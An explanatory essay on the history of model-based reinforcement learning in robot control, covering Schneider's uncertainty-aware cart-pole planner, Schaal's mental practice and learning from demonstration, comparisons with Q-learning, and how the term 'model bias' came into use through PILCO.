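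Many reinforcement learning methods of the time encouraged exploration, as the grid version of the puck learner did. Schneider argued that planning with a continuous learned model often requires discouraging it. Such a model makes predictions everywhere, so a planner that treats those predictions as correct may already head into regions without data. He conceded that simpler, more aggressive algorithms would probably do better if there were no disasters to avoid.

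### A distribution instead of a single prediction

To be cautious, the planner needs to know how uncertain each prediction is. Schneider used Bayesian locally weighted regression, which he and Moore had developed a year earlier. It adds a prior, a rough assumption about the local model's coefficients before any data arrive. In *Memory-based Stochastic Optimization*, Moore and Schneider gave each coefficient a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. A few nearby records easily outweigh such a weak prior. Where there are no nearby records, the prior determines the prediction, which is then very uncertain.

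The next table applies a simplified version to the earlier observations of y = x² at 0, 1 and 2. This version estimates a local average instead of a line and assumes a noise variance of 1. If S is the sum of the weights, the estimate is the weighted sum of the y values divided by S + 1/400, and its standard deviation is 1/√(S + 1/400).

| Query | Sum of weights | Estimate | Standard deviation | Truth |
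|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.66 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 16 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The estimate at 4 is poor, but its standard deviation is about nine times as large as at 1.5, and a planner can use that difference. At 10, the true value is five standard deviations from the estimate. Without data, the width of the distribution comes entirely from the prior, so it is only as accurate as the prior.

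Schaal and Atkeson had calculated their prediction intervals in 1993 without a prior, by adapting standard regression statistics. They also adapted cross-validation and a test for outliers to use only nearby data. They tried these methods on noisy data from a function that varied slowly on the left and rapidly on the right. Ordinary cross-validation chose one bandwidth for the whole range, which suited the right side but made the fit follow the noise on the left. Choosing a separate bandwidth for each query worked well on both sides.

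Schaal and Atkeson also tried choosing the bandwidth that gave the narrowest prediction interval. At the right-hand edge, the fit jumped to an almost global line because its interval was narrower than that of the local fit. They noted that such jumps happened only where the intervals were too wide for the data to be trustworthy anyway. Still, the example shows that a less suitable model can have a narrower interval, which matters if a planner treats narrow intervals as a sign of safety.

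Schneider used his distributions to choose actions as well as where to practise. To choose actions, he needed a method that gave a usable distribution even in regions without data.

### Planning with expected costs

Schneider's program followed the usual learning loop, starting with data from an existing controller and stopping when performance no longer improved. It computed each policy by dynamic programming, using the rule

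V_{k+1}(x) = min over u of [L(x, u) + E V_k(x′)]

where L is the cost of the current step, V_k(x′) is the lowest expected cost over k further steps from the next state x′, and E is an average over the model's distribution for x′. A planner that trusts the model uses the same rule but replaces the average with the cost of the single predicted state.

The planner applied this rule on a grid of 9,801 points, with 11 levels for the pole's angle, 9 for its turning speed, 11 for the cart's position and 9 for the cart's speed. At each point, it evaluated 15 forces on the cart. If the distribution for the next state was much narrower than the grid spacing, the planner treated the prediction as certain and interpolated between the surrounding grid points. Otherwise, it averaged the future costs of the possible grid points, weighted by their probabilities. It counted any state outside the grid as a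 failure, with a penalty of 10⁶.

The grid covered pole angles up to 1 radian from upright. Suppose the model predicts that an action will tilt the pole to 0.4 radians. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the limit is six standard deviations away and the risk of failure is negligible. If the standard deviation is 0.29, the chance of passing the limit is about 2%, assuming a normal distribution. That adds 20,000 to the action's expected cost, although the predicted angle is the same.

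As a result, the controller tends to avoid regions with little data. Atkeson's idea of lowering the penalty λ where the model was unreliable would have had nearly the opposite effect.

### The cart-pole experiment

The cart started at rest with the pole upright, 17 units from its target, and had to get there as quickly as possible. The cart must first move away from the target so that the pole leans toward the target. Otherwise, the pole falls backwards as the cart accelerates. Faster trips generally require the pole to lean further.

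Schneider first fitted a linear model to 20 records of small random forces applied near the balanced position. An LQR controller based on this model could bring the cart safely to the target from a distance of 10, though it passed the target several times before stopping. It dropped the pole when the cart started further away.

He then ran the LQR controller from a distance of 1 to collect 50 records for the locally weighted model. A planner that treated this model as correct kept the pole up from a distance of 12 but dropped it from further out. Schneider explained that the path the planner rated best strayed far from the data in the pole's angle and turning speed. The cart's position was not an input to the model, so distance alone did not take the model outside its data, but a longer trip probably made it worthwhile to move faster and tilt the pole further.

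| Controller | Records used | Result from a distance of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 20 | Failure |
| Planner that trusted the model | 50 | Failure |
| Cautious planner, trial 1 | 50 | Cost of 12,393 |
| Cautious planner, trial 2 | 221 | Cost of 7,114 |
| Cautious planner, trial 3 | 272 | Cost of 6,270 |

For scale, a single step at a distance of 17 adds 17², or 289, to the total cost. In the first trial, the cautious controller kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright and overshot the target rather than braking sharply. It moved more aggressively in each later trial and never dropped the pole. The total cost fell by almost half over the three trials, and Schneider saw no significant improvement after that.

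The planner that treated its model as correct used the same 50 records as the cautious planner in its first trial, so their results compare the two ways of treating uncertainty fairly directly. Atkeson's pendulum experiments had no comparison this clean. The first planner's failure is also better evidence that a model can cause a planner to choose a bad path, because the planner completed its computation and chose a path that looked good, but the path led outside the data and the simulated pole fell.

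The comparison covers only the first attempt, and Schneider did not report what happened when the planner that ignored model uncertainty added the data from its crash and tried again. The billiards robot had learned well from its misses, and this planner might also have succeeded after a few failures. Eventual success would have been no use on a production line where one failure was too many, but results from later attempts would have shown how much accounting for uncertainty shortened or lengthened learning.

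Schneider was disappointed that the locally weighted model had improved so little on LQR, and he blamed the narrow range of the data. The wide bandwidth may also have limited the improvement. He scaled each input to run from 0 to 1 and set K to 1, so a record at the opposite end of one input's range still had 37% of full weight. With this much smoothing, the model may have been close to a single linear one.

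### The price of caution

The cautious planner tends to avoid regions where it has no data, so it may miss better movements there. Its costs levelled off after the third trial, but this doesn't show that it had found the best policy. Schneider knew the simulator's equations and could have used dynamic programming to find the lowest possible cost, but he reported no such comparison.

The cautious planner kept learning, unlike the controller in Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, which chose zero action. The task helped, because the cart could not reach its target without moving and tilting the pole. Staying at the start was safe, but it incurred a penalty of 289 per quarter-second step, so after about 14 minutes the total would exceed the penalty for dropping the pole. A task with little penalty for doing nothing would have been a harder test of a planner that was cautious but did not probe.

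Moore and Schneider had seen too much caution in a simulated chemical plant, where the task was to find the best values for six controller settings over 200 steps. They measured regret, the total loss compared with using the best settings from the start.

| Method | Total regret |
|---|---|
| Keep the initial settings | 10.86 |
| Avoid settings that might be disastrous | 4.50 |
| Jump to the settings the model predicts are best | 3.30 |
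| Move gradually as local evidence accumulates | 1.32 |

The method in the second row allowed only settings where even a pessimistic prediction stayed above a disaster threshold, and Moore and Schneider judged it "too cautious" for this plant. The method in the third row relied on the model and lost performance through wild experiments. The most successful method automated the way engineers usually tune a plant, experimenting in a small region and moving only once the data justify it. The shifting setpoint algorithm worked similarly.

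On randomly generated functions with five inputs, the method that avoided possible disasters had fewer of them than the gradual method, which had them in fewer than 1% of its steps. How much caution is worthwhile therefore depends on how bad a disaster would be. In the cart-pole experiment, the penalty for failure was 10⁶, so the saving of 6,123 between the first and third trials would justify an added failure risk of at most 0.6%. A smaller penalty would have allowed riskier plans, but Schneider did not report trying other values.

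He tested the method on one simulated task, with one series of trials from a distance of 17. The grid was also coarse, with pole angles 0.2 radians apart, so the whole first trial took place between the upright position and the nearest grid point on either side. A finer grid would quickly need much more computation, since doubling the number of levels for each of the four state variables multiplies the number of points by 16. For an arm with seven joints, ten levels for each joint's position and speed would give 10¹⁴ points.

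### Errors that persist from step to step

The planner treated the model's error at each step as independent of its error at the previous step. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, described this as treating model uncertainty as noise. Schneider acknowledged that the assumption was false. The state changes little in one step, so a model that underestimates the pole's acceleration now will probably underestimate it at the next step too.

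Independent errors partly cancel over time, while a persistent error keeps pushing in the same direction. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with the system x′ = 0.95x + error. The table gives the standard deviation of x when the error has a standard deviation of 1, leaving out the ordinary noise in the paper's example.

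| Steps | New error at every step | Same unknown error throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 18.5 |

Suppose failure means being more than 10 units too far to one side after ten steps. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of failure is about 0.005% when they are independent and about 11% when the error is the same at every step. With Schneider's penalty for failure, the expected penalty would be about 50 in the first case and more than 100,000 in the second. A planner that assumes independence could therefore choose a path that drifts steadily toward failure.

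Assuming that errors are independent can also make the planner overestimate risk. Suppose the cart spends ten steps in an uncertain region where the model gives each step a 2% chance of failure. If the errors are independent, the total risk is about 18%. But if one unknown feature of the system decides whether all ten steps are safe, the total risk is only 2%, and the planner may avoid a good route. Schneider did not measure which effect was larger for the cart, but drift is the more serious danger for a method meant to prevent disasters.

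Later researchers worked on the same problem in models that also predict a distribution. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found that earlier methods for predicting whole trajectories had wrongly assumed that successive states were independent. One solution is to generate many trajectories and keep the errors consistent within each. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) notes that this removes the assumption but becomes very demanding for long predictions.

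Adding such a correction to Schneider's planner would have been difficult. Dynamic programming on his grid stores one future cost for each state, regardless of how the cart got there. To account for persistent errors, the planner would also have to track the model's errors so far, which would add more dimensions to a four-dimensional grid that was already computationally demanding.

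## Was learning without a model a better choice?

Schneider's cautious planner made a wrong model less dangerous, but it needed a distribution for every prediction and a lot of computation. A robot could instead learn only from the results of its real movements, without a model whose predictions a planner could exploit. But Atkeson kept using models after his planning failures, and he and Schaal kept the model when they added a model-free correction to their planner.

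Whether robots learned better without a model was still an open question in the field. Atkeson and Santamaría (1997) compared the two approaches in *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Schaal approached the question in *Learning From Demonstration* by asking which parts of a learner benefit from seeing a person do the task first.

### Learning costs instead of physics

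Q-learning, a widely used model-free method, learns a number Q(x, u) for each state x and action u. Q(x, u) is the expected total cost if the robot takes action u in state x and acts as well as possible afterwards. The robot chooses the action with the lowest Q without predicting the next state.

In the earlier example of LQR, the model was x′ = 2x + u, each step cost x² + u², and the best action was u = −1.618x. The Q-function for the same problem is

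Q(x, u) = 17.94x² + 16.94xu + 5.24u²

A robot can fit these three coefficients to recorded states, actions and costs without knowing the equation for x′. The action that minimizes Q is again −1.618x. But the coefficients depend on both the physics and the cost function. If the designer doubled the penalty on effort, all three would change and the robot would have to learn them again, while the model would still be correct.

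Suppose the action really has only half the effect that the model predicts, so that x′ = 2x + 0.5u. A controller designed from the model still uses u = −1.618x, and the error grows by 19% at every step. A Q-learner learns from the real costs and would converge to the best action, u = −3.08x. A robot that refitted its linear model would also find the factor of 0.5. Q-learning has a lasting advantage in accuracy only if no choice of constants can make the model right.

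### Practising on the model

Schaal first tested a learner on a simulated pendulum with a motor at its hinge. The motor could exert at most 5 newton-metres of torque, and gravity exerted 9.81 when the pendulum was horizontal, so the motor could hold the pendulum still only within about 31 degrees of vertical. The learner therefore had to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it upright, without building up so much speed that it overshot. Each trial lasted 60 seconds. Schaal measured how long the pendulum spent in the upper half of the circle and considered more than 45 seconds good performance. Learners below that level could usually swing the pendulum up but not stop it at the top.

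This learner used a value function V(x), which, unlike Q, does not depend on the action. To choose an action, it had to predict which state each action would lead to, so it learned a model as well. It was therefore not model-free, but it used the model only to look one step ahead. It also learned a policy.

Before the first trial, the learner used five successful demonstrations from different starting positions to fit its model, its policy or both. When Schaal repeated the experiment, the only change was that the learner carried out five "mental trials" on its learned model after each trial on the simulated pendulum, which stood in for the real world.

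| What the demonstrations supplied | No mental trials | Five mental trials after each real one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Slow | Much faster |
| The model | No faster than with nothing | Good performance in two or three trials |
| The policy | Pumped at once, but took as long to learn to balance | Not reported |
| The policy and the model | About the same as with the policy alone | Not reported |

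The third row shows that the value function was slow to learn. With the demonstrated policy, the learner could pump the pendulum from the start, but it still needed the value function to learn balancing. Schaal explained that a value function is accurate only if the learner explores the whole range of states and actions densely, and five successful demonstrations don't provide that. Giving the learner an initial value function fitted to the demonstrations did not help either. The model was easy to learn, so having an initial one saved almost nothing until the learner could practise on it.

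The idea of mental trials came from Richard Sutton's Dyna. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna as a single learning process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned forward model. Sutton tested it on a navigation task with discrete states, and Schaal adapted it to continuous states.

A corridor of five cells shows why this saves real trials. Suppose the goal lies just beyond cell 5, and the robot's estimates of the number of steps from each cell to the goal all start at zero. Whenever the robot leaves a cell, it sets that cell's estimate to 1 plus the estimate for the next cell.

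| Passes along the corridor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The correct values spread back from the goal by one cell per pass. A robot without a model therefore has to walk the corridor five times, while one that remembers which cell follows which can walk it once and compute the other four passes from memory. In *Learning and Using Models*, Hester and Stone (2011) explained the advantage of models the same way, saying that model-free learners must keep acting in the world for values to propagate back to earlier states.

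Mental practice also spreads the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that cell 2 leads straight to the goal, the estimate for cell 1 settles at 2 instead of 5, however often the robot practises. The next real walk exposes the error, and the robot can then correct both the model and the estimates.

Little was known at the time about how Dyna behaved with imperfect models. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning With An Approximate, Learned Model*, Kuvayev and Sutton described their experiments as the first in which the model was both approximate and learned during the task. They used Mountain Car, a task much like the puck on the hill, and the simplest kind of model, which treats all the states in a cell as a single state.

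### A task where Q-learning kept up

Schaal next simulated a pole on a cart, with the pole starting close to upright, where the physics is nearly linear. The demonstration was 30 seconds of successful balancing. This time he included Q-learning, which truly uses no model of the dynamics.

The Q-learner started from a policy fitted to the demonstrated forces and states, which kept the pole up but was far from optimal. The pole never fell, and after about 120 seconds and 12 rounds of improvement, the learner's policy was practically indistinguishable from the optimal one. It responded to the pole's angle 4.4 times as strongly as the demonstrated policy did, and to the cart's position almost ten times as strongly.

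Schaal saw no real difference in performance on this task between value-function learning with a model and Q-learning without one, partly because both methods used functions of the right form. With four state variables and one action, the Q-function has 15 coefficients. Each round of improvement lasted about 10 seconds, which gave about 600 records at 60 per second.

In *The Gap Between Model-based And Model-free Methods On The Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2018) later compared ways of estimating the future cost of a fixed policy on the same class of problem. They found that as the amount of data grows, a simple model-based method needs fewer samples than a classical model-free one to reach the same accuracy, by a factor that can be at least as large as the number of state variables. This doesn't contradict Schaal's result, because a learner that uses its data less efficiently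 can still reach almost the same policy if it has enough data, and the Q-learner had 7,200 records for 15 coefficients.

Q-learning also had to start with a policy that already kept the pole up. In the example x′ = 2x + u, if the robot does nothing, its error doubles at every step, so its future cost is infinite and there is no Q-function to fit. With a model, the robot can calculate a good policy before it moves. Starting from an arbitrary guess of p = 1, the rule from the LQR example, p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p), gives 3, 4, 4.2 and 4.23, which is close to the final value of 4.236.

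### Pole balancing on the arm

The SARCOS robot arm balanced the pole with its hand instead of a cart. A person first demonstrated the task for 30 seconds in front of the two cameras. Without the demonstration, the robot needed about 10 to 20 trials before it could reliably balance the pole for more than a minute, but after the demonstration it succeeded in a single trial. This worked with poles that differed widely in physical properties and with demonstrations from anyone in the laboratory. In a longer test, the robot balanced a pole for over an hour.

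Both figures come from robots that learned a model, so they measure how much the demonstration helped but not how much having a model did. Schaal concluded that the model-based approach was more robust on the robot, but he reported no Q-learning trials on the arm. He based his conclusion on what he found when he tried to extract a model and a policy from the data.

### Commanded and observed acceleration

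Learning a model on the arm failed at first. The model was supposed to predict the pole's movement from the pole's current state and the hand's acceleration. Schaal used the commanded acceleration and "could not learn such a model reliably" because the arm did not carry out its commands exactly. The robot learned the model once he used the acceleration measured with the cameras instead.

Suppose the arm delivers the full commanded acceleration when it keeps moving in the same direction, but only half when it reverses. The same command then has two different effects on the pole, and a model based on commands averages them. If half the records are reversals, the model learns that a command has 75% of its full effect. If the robot's policy changes and 80% of the records become reversals, the figure falls to 60%. The fitted model changes even though the pole and the arm have not. If the model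 uses the observed acceleration as its input instead, all the records fit the same relationship, because the pole responds to the hand's actual motion.

The remedy corrected the model of the pole, so the controller could now work out the right acceleration, but the arm still could not produce it exactly. This causes little trouble in balancing because the robot corrects its movement 60 times a second, so each command can make up for much of the previous one's error. The robot had far less opportunity to make these corrections during the swing-up.

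Observed accelerations are noisy, though. At 60 frames a second, an error of 1 mm in a single frame can change an acceleration calculated from three neighbouring frames by 7.2 m/s². So the estimates need smoothing, or a fit to enough records for the noise to average out.

### Why the policy was harder to copy

The demonstration contained both the pole's dynamics and the person's policy, but the dynamics were much easier to recover. The pole's motion depends on its current state and the hand's current acceleration, which the cameras could measure. This relationship is the same whether a person or a robot holds the pole.

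A person's hand movement depends partly on things that cameras cannot record. Schaal cited studies in which people balancing a pole used internal state as well as the pole's visible position and speed. People also respond after a delay. Suppose a pole sways once per second and a person accelerates the hand in proportion to the pole's angle 0.2 seconds earlier. A program that fits the hand's acceleration to the pole's current angle would find only 31% of the person's real response.

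The program can look for the delay by including measurements from several earlier frames, but these are nearly identical. In a perfectly steady sway, each frame can be calculated exactly from the two before it, so infinitely many combinations of the frames fit the data equally well. Schaal had this kind of difficulty with delayed commands, and found that the extracted policy could easily turn out to drop the pole. In that case, Q-learning and value-function learning had no usable starting policy.

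The robot's vision delay also made model-free learning harder. To act well on images 0.12 seconds old, a learner without a model has to add the last seven commands to its description of the state. In the cart-pole problem, this raises the number of coefficients in the Q-function from 15 to 78. Schaal's robot instead used its model both to predict the pole's current state from the old images and to calculate its policy.

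These are good reasons to prefer the model on this robot, though they don't establish that Q-learning would have failed. An engineer could have written a crude balancing controller by hand and used that as the starting policy instead of copying a person. Testing this would have shown how many extra attempts Q-learning needed and whether its final policy coped better with the arm's inaccuracies.

### Trials saved and errors avoided

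The main argument for using a model was that it saved time on the robot. Kenji Doya, whose value-learning method Schaal had used, later compared several versions of it by simulating a pendulum swing-up task. Doya found that a policy calculated with a known or learned model did several times better than the actor-critic method, which learns its policy by trial and error. Even with a learned model, swinging up a pole on a cart took several hundred trials. If each trial took a minute on a real robot, 300 trials would take five hours, not counting time spent resetting the equipment.

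Model-free learning removes one source of error, but its estimates of how well each action will work can also be wrong. Choosing the action with the best estimate favours overrated actions, as it does when planning with a model. The errors in model-free learning don't last as long, because when the robot tries an overrated action and fails, the result enters its data directly and no fixed equation of motion prevents the estimate from being corrected.

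The better choice depends on whether a robot can learn a good model faster than it can learn a good policy directly. In *Learning and Control with Inaccurate Models*, Kolter (2010) wrote that model-based methods perform very well with an accurate model, but that hidden state and unknown parts of the system often make such a model very hard to build. Schaal's robot could learn an accurate model of the pole from 30 seconds of video, but not of its own arm.

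### Where practice on a model carries over

Schaal's simulated pendulum was a favourable case for mental trials. The model had only three inputs (angle, turning speed and torque), and each real trial supplied 3,600 records if the program stored 60 a second. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 1,000 regions, so one trial would supply more than three records per region if they were evenly spread. The motion was smooth, so the model could use nearby records to make predictions, and the simulated motor produced exactly the torque commanded. The limited torque also kept the mental trials from going far into extreme speeds.

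New data arrived after every five mental trials, which limited how long the learner could practise with an error in its model. Local models suited this steady stream because, as Atkeson and colleagues had found, new records did not interfere with old ones.

Atkeson's pendulum had similar physics, but each swing gave him only about 120 records, and his planner had to find a complete movement before the robot could collect any more. A learner that uses mental trials can work with a poor model for a while, because each update to its value function needs only a one-step prediction. A simulated swing that drifts from the real one can still be useful practice if it stays in states where the one-step predictions are accurate.

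More complex tasks often fail to meet this condition. Plaat and colleagues noted in a survey of later methods that how much training time a model saves depends on its accuracy, which is hard to achieve in high-dimensional problems with few samples. Roice, Panahi and colleagues (2024) reported in *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* that Dyna-style learning with a learned model is often worse than model-free learning, even though it uses more memory and computation. They attributed this to inaccurate models that generate invalid states, especially over many steps. For example, a simulated arm might pass through a table, making any value the learner assigns to positions beyond it useless.

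Dyna is nevertheless still used for its original purpose. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats it as one of the two main lines of model-based reinforcement learning, the one in which the model mostly generates extra training data. Researchers have also found ways to limit the damage from bad predictions. In *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-Based Acceleration*, several simple ways of adding a learned model to Q-learning barely helped on simulated robot tasks. Fitting locally linear models and keeping the imagined movements short and close to real data produced a large improvement. Roice and colleagues also restricted their models to small regions, each around a subgoal, so the learner never had to simulate a long movement step by step.

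## Who called the problem "model bias", and when?

Schaal, Schneider and Atkeson did not use the phrase "model bias" in the three papers where they most directly discussed planning with a learned model that might be wrong. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used it in *PILCO* (2011) and cited work by the 1990s groups when they defined it. They did not claim to have invented the term, which may be older.

### The wording of the 1990s papers

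| Paper | Description of the problem | Use of "bias" |
|---|---|---|
| Schaal | The "certainty equivalence principle" | Prior knowledge that helps a learner |
| Schneider | A method that "assumes the model is correct" | None |
| Atkeson | "Modeling error" and "structural modeling errors" | To oversmooth data deliberately |

Schaal's mental simulations depended on certainty equivalence, so he did not present it as a fault. Schneider, however, wrote that this assumption is often wrong, especially early in learning, and that this may be harmless in software or simulation but can be catastrophic in a physical system.

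Atkeson came closest to naming the effect itself when he described oversmoothing as one solution to "this error amplification". He was describing what the planner does to the model's errors, whereas Schneider was describing an assumption the designer makes before planning starts. That assumption can be false without any amplification, for example if the model overestimates the cost of every plan by the same amount.

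Model bias therefore differs from modeling error. A model has modeling errors even if nobody plans with it, while model bias arises when a robot plans as though those errors did not exist.

### Several meanings of "bias"

In statistics, the bias of a method is its average error over many fresh datasets, and its variance is how much its predictions differ between them. Neither directly measures whether a planner will choose well.

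Suppose a planner must choose between two actions with real costs of 10 and 11. One model always overestimates both costs by 2. The other overestimates or underestimates each cost by 1.5, with equal probability and independently for each action.

| Model | Bias | Mean squared error | How often the planner chooses the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 too high | 2 | 4 | Never |
| 1.5 too high or too low | 0 | 2.25 | A quarter of the time |

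The second model has no statistical bias and is more accurate on average, but unlike the first model, it misleads the planner when it predicts 11.5 for the better action and 9.5 for the worse one. A flexible nonparametric model can have this problem because it fits the data closely, including the noise. "Model bias" is therefore a slightly unfortunate name for a problem that can come from variance.

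Atkeson used "bias" as a verb. Biasing a nonparametric method towards oversmoothing means accepting some statistical bias in return for less variance. In the example, the scattered errors would become more alike. Oversmoothing can therefore reduce model bias by adding statistical bias.

Schaal used "bias" in a third sense, to mean assumptions that narrow down what a learner has to consider. He wrote that people extract "initial biases" from instructions and demonstrations, and he wanted robots to do the same. Every learner needs some assumptions of this kind, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of records.

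### Averaging over models on a helicopter

Schneider had tested his cautious planner only in simulation. A few years later, Bagnell and Schneider applied a related idea to a real helicopter in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods* (2001). They built on earlier evidence that maximizing the average reward over the uncertainty in a model leads to safer and more robust controllers.

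Suppose three models fit the data equally well, and the designer has to choose between two controllers.

| Model | Cost of controller A | Cost of controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Average | 6.0 | 4.3 |

A planner that happened to fit model 1 and used it alone would choose A. A planner that averaged over all three models would choose B, which performs slightly worse than A under models 1 and 2 but far better under model 3.

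Bagnell and Schneider also briefly considered criteria that put more weight on robustness or exploration. In this example, a designer concerned with the worst case would compare a cost of 13 for A with 5 for B, and choose B by a wider margin. A designer who wanted to explore might prefer A, because they could tell from its cost whether model 3 was right, while the costs of B are almost the same under every model. Schneider had left this kind of probing out of his cart-pole planner.

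Their controller flew an autonomous helicopter, and they reported that it was robust and performed well. The flight shows that the approach could work outside simulation, but it can't by itself show how much the averaging contributed.

Bagnell and Schneider wrote of "model uncertainty" in the abstract of their helicopter paper. Deisenroth and Rasmussen later described this work, together with Schneider's earlier planner, as a way to account for model bias. The helicopter paper thus connects the ideas of the 1990s to PILCO, but it is not clear that it belongs to the history of the term "model bias".

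### The definition in PILCO

Deisenroth and Rasmussen called model bias one of the key problems of model-based reinforcement learning. They defined it as these methods' built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment accurately enough. They added that it matters most when the robot has only a few samples and no informative prior knowledge of the task.

The PILCO paper cites Schneider, Schaal, and Atkeson and Santamaría directly after this definition. Schneider and Schaal did not use the term, although the placement of the citations could easily suggest that it came from those papers. The term dates from 2011 at the latest, but an earlier use might still turn up in Atkeson and Santamaría's comparison or in Deisenroth's 2010 doctoral thesis, which the PILCO paper cites for the details of the method.

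The definition fits Schneider's description of the problem better than Atkeson's, because it covers unjustified confidence in a model but not a planner's tendency to exploit model errors that make a plan look better than it is. Deisenroth and Rasmussen did not cite the paper in which Atkeson described that tendency.

They illustrated the danger with several curves that all pass through the same few data points but diverge away from them. A robot that keeps only one of these curves treats its predictions away from the data as certain, even though they are essentially arbitrary.

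### How PILCO plans with an uncertain model

PILCO stands for probabilistic inference for learning control. It keeps the usual learning loop but replaces the single model with a Gaussian process, a nonparametric method that assigns probabilities to all the functions that might have produced the data. The robot first applies random actions and records the results. It then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the data, so that it predicts the change in state from one time step to the next.
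2. Predict a probability distribution over the states at every step of a trial under the current policy.
3. Calculate how the expected cost would change with each constant in the policy, adjust the constants, and return to step 2 until the cost stops falling.
4. Run the improved policy once on the real system and add the new data.

An example with a single record shows what the Gaussian process contributes. Suppose that with no data, it predicts a change of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot then observes a change of exactly 1 at one point. At a distance d from that point, the record's influence is k = exp(−d²/2). The predicted change there is k, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²).

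| Distance from the record | Predicted change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Far from the recorded data, the model predicts almost no change, but the standard deviation shows that this prediction is based on almost no information. A planner that used only the middle column would plan as if the state did not change there, whatever the robot did.

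In the second step, PILCO averages over the plausible functions at each moment and approximates the result as a normal distribution with the correct mean and spread. This requires no sampling and no grid of states like the one that limited Schneider's planner to a few state variables. In Deisenroth and Rasmussen's experiments, PILCO learned to balance a simulated unicycle with twelve state variables after about 20 trials, or roughly 30 seconds of experience. In 1,000 test runs, the learned controller kept it upright about 93% of the time.

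PILCO was less cautious than Schneider's planner because it used a different cost function. Schneider assigned a cost of 10⁶ to dropping the pole, whereas the cost in PILCO rises from 0 at the target to at most 1 far away. A function with this shape is 1 − exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the target.

| Predicted state | Cost if the prediction is certain | Expected cost with a standard deviation of 2 |
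|---|---|---|
| At the target | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 units away | 0.9999 | 0.88 |

Uncertainty makes a policy look worse when the predicted state is at the target, but better when it is three units away, because the state might be closer than predicted. At that distance, uncertainty also gives the search a direction to follow, because moving the predicted state 0.1 units closer lowers the expected cost by about 0.008 if the prediction is uncertain, but by only 0.0001 if it is certain.

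The robot therefore has a reason to try uncertain actions while it is far from its goal, without any separate reward for exploring. Schneider's method was meant to prevent disasters during learning, but this cost function would not do so, because it would assign a crash no higher cost than any other state far from the target.

### What the cart-pole experiments tested

Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a freely swinging pendulum. The cart weighed 0.7 kg, the pendulum weighed 0.325 kg, and the motor could push with up to 10 newtons. The policy had to swing the pendulum up and balance it in the middle of the track. PILCO learned the policy's 305 parameters from 17.5 seconds of experience, spread over at most ten trials.

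They compared this with published methods that had learned a cart-pole task from scratch, and PILCO needed less than a tenth as much experience as any of them. Some of the others had learned only the easier task of balancing the pole. The comparison left out methods that used demonstrations, so it did not include Atkeson's swing-up on the SARCOS arm. His robot had succeeded on its third attempt, after about six seconds of swinging, but it started from a human demonstration and used a separately learned controller for balancing.

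The real experiment shows that PILCO learned quickly, but it did not test model bias, because Deisenroth and Rasmussen did not also try a version that ignored uncertainty on the real cart. They tested such a version in simulation, keeping the Gaussian process's mean prediction, discarding its uncertainty and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. This version failed to learn from scratch.

They explained that the first data contained no states near the target. When the simulated trial left the region of the data, the predictions returned to the prior mean with complete confidence, as in the middle column of the Gaussian process table, and were essentially useless. This is good evidence that trusting a model fitted to little data can prevent any learning, but weaker evidence for Atkeson's claim that planners seek out favourable errors, since a model that predicts almost no change gives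 a planner little to exploit.

PILCO also kept one simplification from Schneider's planner, treating the error at each time step as independent of the last. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledged that this could underestimate the uncertainty, but they thought their normal approximation usually overestimated it. Their simulations suggested that predictions using both approximations were usually not overconfident.

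### How the ideas travelled

The 1990s researchers knew one another's work well. Moore wrote papers with both Atkeson and Schneider, and Schneider's Bayesian regression grew out of the locally weighted methods that Atkeson, Moore and Schaal had developed. He credited Atkeson with suggesting that caution and probing, which control engineers had used with linear models of a whole system, might also work with local models. Schneider cited Atkeson's paper on local trajectory optimizers and a 1995 invited talk on active learning.

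Schaal and Schneider then published in the same conference volume, where Schaal's paper ends on page 1046 and Schneider's begins on page 1047. A year later, Atkeson published his own account of planning failures. Its 17 references include Schaal's paper but not Schneider's, nor the comparison Atkeson wrote with Santamaría.

The omission left readers of Atkeson's paper without a reference to Schneider's experiments, the clearest comparison of a planner that treated its model as correct with one that did not. Atkeson may have known of the results and left them out because conference papers were short and the two men had chosen different remedies.

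Deisenroth worked at the University of Washington and Rasmussen at Cambridge, so PILCO came from outside these groups. They wrote that it built on Schneider's approach, and they thanked Bagnell and Jan Peters, who had written with Schaal, for suggestions on presenting the work. These contacts help explain how the ideas reached them, but not who first used the name "model bias".

Two years later, Peters and Deisenroth co-wrote *Probabilistic model-based imitation learning* (Englert, Paraschos and colleagues, 2013), about teaching a robot arm by demonstration. The paper refers to "learning bias due to model errors" and cites Atkeson and Santamaría, Schneider, and PILCO for the problem, but again not Atkeson's paper on nonparametric models. The citations were becoming standard, but the wording was still not settled, even among people who had worked closely together.

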